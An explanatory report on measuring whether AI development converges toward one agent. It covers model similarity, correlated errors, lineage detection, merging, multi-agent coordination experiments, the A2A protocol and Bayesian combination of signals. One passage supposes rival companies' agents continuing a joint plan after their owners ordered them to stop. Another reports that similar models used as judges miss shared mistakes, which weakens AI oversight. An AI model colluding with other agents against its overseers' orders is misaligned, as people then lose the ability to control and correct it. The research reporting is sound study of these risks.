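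If both companies published success rates on the same kinds of task, a forecaster could record when each reached 25%, 50% and 75%. If the rival's lag grew from two months at 25% to four at 50% and eight at 75%, that would be strong evidence of convergence toward one agent. A constant two-month lag would be evidence of stable multipolarity, but weaker evidence if both companies were improving so fast that two months meant a large gap in capability.

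## Measuring how alike and how closely related models are

A count of companies can make AI look more varied than it is. Suppose five companies each have 20% of a market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 2,000. If four of them sell adapted versions of the same open-weight model, counting by model instead of by company gives:

80² + 20² = 6,800

That is equivalent to about 1.5 models with equal shares.

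Companies that train their own models from scratch can also end up with similar ones. They use much of the same public text and many of the same published methods, and compete on the same benchmarks. Some also train on text generated by a rival's model.

It helps to measure three things separately: how similar models' answers are to questions with no correct answer, how often models make the same mistakes, and whether one model descends from another. The results can differ, since unrelated models may make the same mistakes and descendants of one model may behave quite differently after further training.

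### Answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

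The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers paired at random scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers also shared wording. When asked to describe a slim iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching".

However, random pairs are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 is therefore little evidence that two models had the same idea. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs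 with different ideas (20–32% of which did).

Sorting the answers by their content avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may have learned it from us. Nobody knows whether people today would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

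The wording of a request also affects how similar the answers are. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be sorted. Asking for something less predictable reduced this to about 35%, but also made more answers impossible to sort. A forecaster who tracks similarity from year to year should therefore keep the requests the same.

### Agreement on wrong answers

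On factual questions, good models agree mostly because they are right, so shared mistakes show more about how alike they are than overall agreement does. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of the questions. A higher figure, such as 12%, means their errors are correlated.

| Result | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
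|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |

Two models with these accuracies could both be wrong on at most 20% of questions, which is 16 points more than expected by chance. These two are 8 points above chance, so the correlation is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5.

Models that get the same question wrong may still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

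Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the others 15% each, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong option is.

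Another problem is that more accurate models agree more often even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy with this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each 80% accurate would give the same answer on about 65.3% of four-option questions. Both would be right on 64%, and they would choose the same wrong answer on a third of the 4% where both are wrong. Suppose the correlated models in the table, which are both right on 72% of questions, choose the same wrong answer on another 8%. They then agree on 80%, and their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A similarity of zero would mean that they agree no more often than expected by chance. The full version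 of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models were more alike. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. If this pattern continues, the best models will share more and more of their weaknesses.

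### Newer models and second suppliers

The pattern was still visible in 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. The three models, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, their combined verdict was worth about as much as that of this many independent judges:

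3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Two perfect models would appear to make the same errors on a test with wrong labels. If 2% of the labels were wrong, those labels would account for about a quarter of the apparent errors of a judge that scored 92%.

Adding a model from a second supplier provides less independence than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found only a modest difference on a mixture of tests, with correlations of 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. In Hossain and colleagues' data, pairing leading models with small open-weight ones reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were much less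 accurate, so the correlation may have fallen because they made extra mistakes, not because they caught the leading models' mistakes.

Correlations between models vary widely by task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figure is a useful baseline because a surprising event can make even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over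 62 tasks. These were the two best models compared, while the weaker ones closely resembled one another, the opposite of the usual pattern.

Correlations between pairs of models can also miss failures that all the models share. For example, three models might answer 100 questions in four groups of 25. All three get the first group wrong, and each also gets a different one of the other groups wrong. Each model is then wrong on 50 questions, and any two are both wrong on 25, the number expected if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong on 25 questions, twice the 12.5 that independence would predict.

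Chen found a similar excess in practice. In one test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models implied only 2.3%. Because only 17 problems were failed by every model, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. This rate matters more than the average correlation to someone who keeps a backup supplier, because switching suppliers would not help with those problems.

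### How one model descends from another

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The new model's weights start as a copy of its parent's and usually stay close to them. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying weights and can help followers catch up. Merging combines the weights of two or more models.

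Developers often don't disclose a model's ancestry. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. For open-weight models, researchers can compare the weights instead. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in two models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. In one test, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it made no false matches. Other methods can determine which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that its method correctly identified the parent in all 37 parent–child pairs from three model families, even after the weights had been stored at lower precision.

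Comparisons of weights can still lead to disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between one pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the corresponding pattern in a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, which leaves no trace in them, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. In these cases, behaviour may be the only clue. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Such close agreement suggests a common origin but doesn't prove it.

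Documents can reveal less direct kinds of descent. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the models and datasets behind four unusually well-documented releases and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Both figures are minimums, because developers may not document every model they use. The developers of Olmo 3, for example, used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B both to write training examples and to judge answers during training. Part of the training data for another model, DR Tulu, came from Claude Sonnet 3.7.

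This kind of dependency gives the older model's developer no control over the finished product. Alibaba can't change or switch off Olmo 3. Alibaba would have some power only if Olmo's developers needed its next model to make their own and had no substitute.

### Averaging two models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes merging from an ensemble, which runs several models and combines their answers. Merging produces one new set of weights, which takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

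The simplest method is to average the parents' weights. Suppose a base model has just three parameters, (2, 4, 6). One company fine-tunes it for law and gets (3, 4, 6), and another fine-tunes it for medicine and gets (2, 4, 8). The average is:

½ × (3, 4, 6) + ½ × (2, 4, 8) = (2.5, 4, 7)

The merged model has half of each change. With luck, this is enough to make it fairly good at both subjects.

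This works because each position does the same job in both parents, but models trained separately may do the same job in different positions. For example, two tiny models might both have learned to multiply a number by four. Each sends the number along two paths, multiplies it twice on each path, and adds the results.

| Model | First path | Second path | Total multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 2 | 0 × 0 | 4 |
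| B | 0 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Average of A and B | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 2 |

Both parent models give correct answers, but the model made by averaging their parameters does not. Real models have billions of parameters and can encode the same ability in many more ways. *Model Merging* (2026) therefore states that merging arbitrary models is not feasible and that all the parents should be fine-tuned from the same base model.

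Rival frontier developers can't simply average their models, because their weights are mostly secret and separately trained models may not even have the same number of parameters. Two companies that merged could share data and methods to train a new model, but that wouldn't combine the weights of their existing models.

Merging is also fairly rare among open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the documented family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that merges were considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model. However, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents.

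Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes more common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become connected in one family network. A single merge is enough to connect two families, so this would look like convergence on a chart even if there were no change in who controlled any of the models. For example, merging a model from a family of 1,000 with one from a family of 2,000 would produce a network of 3,001 models, including the new one.

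### From similar models to one agent

Merging models' weights creates a new model without removing the originals, and anyone who has the originals can keep using them. By contrast, the microbes that joined to form the complex cell lost their independence.

Similar models can also work for opposing sides, as when one copy of a model negotiates for a buyer and another copy for the seller. But they may share weaknesses. If two armies flew drones guided by the same model, a trick that confused one side's drones might also confuse the other's.

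When organizations use similar models, their separate decisions can sometimes have the same effect as a central one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by all 20. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the overlap may not all be error. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer would have had less chance of an interview elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

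Rivals with similar models may also be worse at checking each other's work. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. If several governments relied on different companies' models to inspect each other's AI, they might all miss the same danger, so a multipolar world could be more fragile than it looked.

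Rising similarity between models is weak evidence about who will hold power, because developers that train on the same text and compete for the same customers could produce increasingly similar models under either outcome. Rival frontier developers abandoning their own base models for a common one would be much stronger evidence of convergence. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a switch has a 20% chance of happening within three years under convergence and a 4% chance under stable multipolarity. The likelihood ratio is 5, so observing the switch would raise the forecaster's probability of convergence from 50% to 83%.

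Those numbers are illustrative, and they would fit a closed base model better than an open one. If OpenAI, Google and Meta all built on a model licensed from Anthropic, Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version. If they all built on the same open-weight model, their models would still share an ancestor, but no supplier would have that power over them, at least as long as one of them could train a successor.

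The other development to watch for is one lineage displacing the rest. Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of adapted open models to the developers of the original models. Counted this way, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 had grown from about 20% to more than 50% by 2025. Open models had therefore moved away from a single lineage, despite the recent rise of DeepSeek and Qwen.

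Another useful indicator is the number of separately trained lineages, open or closed, that have a model no more than a year behind the best. A fall from five to one that lasted two years would be strong evidence that one lineage was displacing the others. If the other lineages only lost users, the evidence would be weaker, because customers can return to a lineage as long as someone can still improve it.

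## Measuring whether many agents act as one

Similar models don't necessarily act together, and a company can build a well-organised team from very different ones. To judge whether a group of AI agents amounts to one agent, an observer has to look at how the agents interact.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent buys stock from a wholesaler's sales agent. The two could be related in any of these ways:

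| Relation | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The agents exchange prices | Look for messages between them |
| Coordination | They arrange for the van to arrive when staff are there to unload it | See whether one agent adjusts when the other changes its plans |
| Common control | One company owns both agents | Find out who can stop or redirect both |
| A shared goal that survives conflicts of interest | Each agent turns down a better deal for its owner to protect a joint plan | Offer one agent a gain at the other's expense and see whether it accepts |

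Communication and coordination are weak evidence that two agents are one, because rivals do both. Armies at war, for example, negotiate prisoner exchanges and keep to the agreed time and place. Common control and a shared goal are much stronger evidence. A shared goal is the hardest to establish. One test is to offer an agent a reward for betraying the other, but the agent might refuse only because it expects to be caught. A refusal is good evidence of a shared goal only if the reward is valuable to the agent and it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

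### When the whole predicts more than its parts

One way to look for collective agency is to measure whether a group's behaviour has structure that its members' separate behaviour doesn't explain. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) developed a test of this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

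Synergy is information that several things provide only in combination. For example, someone tosses two fair coins, and the question is whether they match. Seeing either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so it provides zero bits about the answer. Seeing both provides one bit, which settles the question.

Riedl applies this idea to groups that change over time. The main test has four steps:

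1. Record each agent's state in every round, along with some measure of the whole group's state.
2. Calculate how much the group's current state reveals about its next state.
3. Calculate how much each agent's current state reveals about the group's next state, and add these amounts together.
4. Subtract the total in step 3 from the amount in step 2.

With I standing for mutual information, the score is:

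score = I(group now; group next) − [I(agent 1 now; group next) + … + I(agent n now; group next)]

A positive score means that the group's state predicts its future better than the members' states do separately. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails, and the group's state is whether they match. The faces change at random, but whether they match never changes. The group's state therefore predicts its next state perfectly, while neither agent's face alone helps predict it, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

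The test can miss groups whose members all do the same thing. If two agents alternate together between heads and tails, the face they share predicts the next one perfectly. Either agent's face alone does too, so the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit. Riedl acknowledges that overlapping information between members can make the score negative even when there is synergy. A hundred drones obeying the same order might therefore fail the test, so a low score is poor evidence against common control.

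A measure of synergy can also detect it between opponents. Suppose two coins are tossed, and one gambler wins if they match while another wins if they differ. Who is richer the next day depends on the combination of the coins, although the gamblers want opposite things. Riedl warns that synergy is a property of how parts relate to a whole, and that it occurs in very simple systems. Finding it shows that a group is organised but not that its members share a goal.

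### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tried the test on groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

A target of 55 shows why this is difficult. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that react identically will go back and forth between these totals forever. They can win if five of them settle on 5 and the other five on 6, without discussing who guesses which number.

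Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules and advice on how to search for a number. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

The analysis defined each agent's state as how far its guess was from an equal share of the target, and the group's state as the error in the total. The scores were typically above zero under all three sets of instructions, but only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, at a threshold that about 5% would pass by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so this version of the test can't reliably show whether a particular group is acting as a unit. About 32% of groups passed a second version, which predicts the joint next move of pairs of agents.

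The instructions affected how the groups were organised, but the groups won about equally often under all three. Agents told to think about the others took on more distinct and lasting roles. The current guesses of three such agents also helped predict the group's future error, which was not the case under the other instructions. Neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

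This kind of analysis is prone to false positives. Games last only a few rounds, and small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. Ten agents that are all told "too high" will also move together even if they aren't coordinating. Riedl therefore compared the results with scrambled copies of the data. One kind of scrambling swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles but keeps the group's total the same. Another rearranges the rounds, which breaks up patterns over time. Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that search for the number mechanically without trying to coordinate.

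The result sometimes depended on the choice of control. In a stricter version of the test on pairs, groups told to think about the others were the only ones to pass when Riedl used the mechanical agents as the baseline, but the only ones to fail when Riedl instead removed steady trends over time. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data, which may be right, but a measure this sensitive to the choice of control needs more work before anyone relies on it outside the laboratory.

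Results varied across four other models. Groups running the small Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of games, while those running Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60–75%. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in a loop, reconsidering its guess to allow for what the others might do. Telling it to repeat its last guess when this happened reduced the problem.

All of this concerns a single game. To test a deployed team, an analyst would have to choose a measure of the group's state, such as the number of late deliveries at a shipping firm, and get records of what every agent did. A company has such records for its own agents but rarely for anyone else's.

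### How a group's size changes its choices

Agents can settle on a common choice without anyone directing them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. The game repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

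Because running thousands of models at once would be very expensive, Flint and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to pick each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used the resulting table to simulate large populations. They checked the simulations against games between real models. The study covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and every agent in a population used the same model.

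Playing in a group could strengthen or reverse a model's preference, or create one where there had been none. For example, a single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned toward "straight", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". All four models started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

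Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that ended on the same word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. In small groups, luck in the first few encounters can decide the result. If every agent starts by picking at random, the share choosing one word will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only 0.5 points in a group of 10,000. In a large group, even a slight tendency in how the model reacts to its memories can therefore decide the result every time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

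These results make it easier to imagine thousands of agents moving in the same direction with nobody in charge. But the naming game has no conflict of interest, since both players always gain by agreeing. Drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road for this reason, and that doesn't make them one agent. The reversals also weaken common control, because a developer that tests one copy of its model may be wrong about what ten thousand copies will do.

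### Selfish instructions in large groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which agents do have conflicting interests. In the public goods game, each agent has one point, which it can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players, so each agent ends with two points if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. But in a group of four, an agent gets back only half of its own contribution. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 points, so the incentive to keep the point is even stronger.

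Two other games have a similar problem. In the collective risk game, everybody benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, agents harvest something like a forest, which recovers only if they limit how much they take.

Willis and colleagues instructed models to write complete strategies in advance, either cooperative or selfish, and ran these as programs. They then simulated users who chose both the model and the type of strategy to request, and who tended to copy other users who were earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on group size. In the table, 0% is the worst possible outcome for the group and 100% is the best.

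| Game | Outcome in groups of 4 | Outcome in groups of 64 | Users choosing cooperation, groups of 4 | Users choosing cooperation, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

These figures are for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, compared six models and reported that newer ones tended to produce worse outcomes for the group when users put their own gain first. This may be partly because newer models follow instructions better. The older Mistral 7B wrote much the same strategies whether the researchers asked for selfish or cooperative ones, so asking it to be selfish did little harm. The later version doesn't repeat the comparison with older models, so it is unclear whether newer models are worse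 in this respect.

In the February version, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies for the collective risk game assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds. The other players couldn't know about it, and when they didn't follow it, the strategies punished them by refusing to contribute, with disastrous results in groups of 16 or more. A single message might have prevented this. Real agents can usually send messages, build reputations and change their strategies, so the simulations probably exaggerate how badly large groups would do.

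The study is evidence that copies of a model don't automatically pursue the same goal. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote every player's strategy, yet when most of the strategies in a group were selfish, nearly every player refused to contribute to the public good.

However, failures of this kind could also lead to more central control. If agents working for different companies kept exhausting a shared resource, the companies would have a reason to accept common rules and an enforcer. Willis and colleagues recommend reputations, communication channels and limits on what agents may do. All of these could leave the agents independent, but an enforcer that could shut down any agent would be a step toward a single authority. Because the failures themselves fit both outcomes, forecasters can learn more from how people respond to them.

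### A common protocol for rival companies

Agents from different companies increasingly have a standard way to work together. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the most prominent standard. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing what it can do, where to reach it and how other agents can prove their identity to it. Another agent reads the card and sends a request. The receiving agent can answer at once, open a task that the sender can track, ask for more information or refuse. The sender sees only what the receiving agent returns and has no access to its reasoning, memory or tools.

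Google announced the A2A protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the non-profit Linux Foundation two months later. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the number of supporters has grown from just over 50 to more than 150. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) notes that they include direct competitors. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass work to agents inside other companies' apps, and can start a call in Tencent's WeChat.

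Wide adoption of the A2A protocol is evidence that agents communicate and perhaps coordinate, but not that they have merged. Like email, A2A has no central operator, and an agent that uses it can still turn down work, keep its methods secret and bargain for its owner. Adoption could even help several powers persist, because customers can switch suppliers more easily when all of them use the same protocol. Adoption would point more toward convergence if one company came to run a registry that agents needed in order to find each other, and could remove its rivals from it.

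There appear to be no public figures for how much work agents of different companies send each other. The closest substitutes are counts of agent cards. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports a search of 36.1 million domains that found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory of companies that offer services to other software, lists 421 providers with a card, but only 258 have one that fully follows the specification. Both counts miss an unknown number of agents whose cards companies share privately, and neither shows whether anyone uses the agents it includes.

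A count of A2A messages would mix traffic between companies with traffic inside them. For example, the data company Eon uses A2A to connect specialist agents within its own assistant, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon's engineers found that the protocol doesn't pass along the identity of the person asking.

Payments look like a better measure, since money usually passes between different owners. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments by agents on Base, a public blockchain. But many of these payments may mean very little. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied x402, the most widely used system for these payments, and found that inflating the count costs almost nothing. The blockchain doesn't show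 who controls a payment, so one person could be paying themselves.

The sums are also tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined 11.64 million x402 payments on Base totaling $639,049, an average of about five cents each. There were 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 payment volume fell by 93% during 2026. A cumulative count like Chainalysis's cannot fall, so it would not show such a drop.

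The cloud companies that host many of these agents could publish more useful figures: how many tasks pass between agents with different owners, and how often the receiving agent refuses. A falling refusal rate could mean that agents had become less independent, or just that they were sending each other more sensible requests.

### Four checks from evolution

The marks of a major evolutionary transition suggest further checks, because observers can look for counterparts of each one in deployed agents.

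| Check | How to carry it out | Agents run by one company | Agents of rival companies using A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Swap two agents' jobs and measure how much worse the work gets | Common, but easy to reverse | Common, as between any buyer and supplier |
| Suppression of internal conflict | Give one agent a chance to gain at the group's expense | The company can monitor, correct or remove it | Contracts and courts limit cheating, but the agents are meant to favour their owners |
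| Loss of independent operation | Disconnect an agent and measure how much of its work it can still do | Often severe | Usually limited, if other suppliers exist |
| Joint copying or deletion | See whether anyone can copy, update or delete one agent without the rest | The company can do either | Each company copies and deletes its own |

Specialisation is weaker evidence that many parts act as one in AI systems than it is in animals. A liver cell can't become a nerve cell, but if a company runs its billing agent and its scheduling agent on the same general-purpose model, it can swap their jobs by swapping their instructions and access rights. Agents that were each trained at length for one task would be harder to replace.

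A company's team of AI agents could meet all four conditions. Suppose a shipping firm's agents can't work alone, the firm removes any that cause trouble, and it opens new branches by copying the whole team. It would be reasonable to call this team one agent, though it would still have no power over any other firm. It would also fail Rainey's test in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* for evolving as a unit, unless the firm copied successful teams more often than others and the copies kept the traits that made those teams different.

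Rival companies' agents currently seem to meet only the condition of specialisation, and only to the extent that their owners do different things. The disconnection check is the most practical one to repeat. Each company could cut its agents off from all outside agents for one day a year and record how much of their normal work they finished. If the figure for most large companies fell from 90% to 20% over five years, their agents would have become heavily dependent on one another, even if ownership and market shares hadn't changed. Dependence alone would not make them one agent, since they could still fight over prices. The result would also need a breakdown by supplier, because relying on one irreplaceable agent is more dangerous than relying on twenty that compete.

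The strongest evidence would be agents of rival companies continuing a joint plan after their owners had ordered them to stop. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 10% chance of happening at several major companies within five years under convergence, and a 1% chance under stable multipolarity. Seeing it would give a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability of convergence from 50% to 91%. Not seeing it would give a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, and lower the probability only to about 48%. These numbers are illustrative, but if such incidents are unlikely even under convergence, years without one are only weak evidence against it.

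## Combining the signals and deciding what to change

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 points both ways. Developers have held only short leads over one another, as one would expect if several powers are going to persist, but the largest developers have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. Forecasters have to turn this mixed evidence into a probability, and governments, funders and developers then have to decide whether that probability is a reason to act.

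### Four signals and one probability

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between convergence and stable multipolarity, and observes four things over a year. The forecaster gives each observation a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it under convergence divided by the probability of seeing it under stable multipolarity. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

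| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads between developers stay short | 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| One developer's share of computing power rises | 1.3 | 0.65 | 39% |
| The same developer's share of revenue rises | 1.5 | 0.975 | 49% |
| Agents of different companies coordinate more | 1.2 | 1.17 | 54% |

The final odds of 1.17 correspond to a probability of 1.17 ÷ 2.17, or 54%.

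Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. Computing power and revenue probably aren't. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity in each year. Revenue also pays for more chips, so each signal affects the other.

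If the rise in revenue merely repeats the rise in computing power, the forecaster has counted one piece of evidence twice. Dropping revenue gives:

0.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 0.78

The probability of convergence is then 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or 44%. The same four observations are now slight evidence against convergence instead of for it.

Two signals may also overlap only partly. In that case, the forecaster should ask how probable the rise in revenue was *given that computing power had risen*:

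| Probability that the developer's revenue share rises | Convergence | Stable multipolarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at computing power | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Knowing that its share of computing power rose | 84% | 70% | 1.2 |

Using 1.2 instead of 1.5 for revenue gives combined odds of 0.94, or a probability of 48%, which is probably closer to the truth than either extreme. Friar's figures cover one company during three years in which revenue and computing power both roughly tripled annually, and any two quantities that triple every year will seem to move together. In 2026 the two diverged, as Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while still spending less on computing power.

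Double-counting related signals is a common mistake. In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people treat such signals as independent, so their beliefs swing too far. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems with overlapping sources. A second source that repeats the first unavoidably adds little information, and a person who treats their agreement as confirmation adds an avoidable error.

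A forecaster can also overcount a single signal by treating repeated readings as independent. Suppose leads stay short for four quarters and the forecaster gives each quarter a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Even odds of convergence would fall to 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which cuts the probability from 50% to 6%. But a lead that was short in March is likely to be short in June under either hypothesis, so the ratios for the later quarters should be much closer to 1.

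Dependence between signals can also make evidence stronger. If a developer's share of computing power has risen for several years but its lead is still short, the extra chips apparently have not produced a long lead. That combination may be stronger evidence against convergence than the two separate ratios imply.

### Varying the inputs

Before trusting the 54%, the forecaster should see how much it depends on each guess.

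| Change to the example | Combined ratio | Probability of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 54% |
| Drop revenue | 0.78 | 44% |
| Drop revenue and agent coordination | 0.65 | 39% |
| Drop revenue, and treat short leads as weaker evidence (0.8) | 1.25 | 56% |
| Drop revenue, and treat short leads as stronger evidence (0.25) | 0.39 | 28% |

Several of these inputs are open to doubt. Agent coordination may deserve a ratio of 1, because common protocols also make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Short public leads would be weaker evidence if developers were keeping much better models to themselves. No one can choose between 0.25 and 0.8 very confidently, so the example's result is best reported as between 30% and 55%.

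The starting point matters even more. After a year of mixed signals with a combined ratio of 1.17, two people who began at 20% and 80% would end at 23% and 82%, almost as far apart as before.

The example also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the forecaster gives "neither" a 30% chance after seeing the evidence, the probability of convergence is 54% of the remaining 70%, or 38%.

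### What a single score hides

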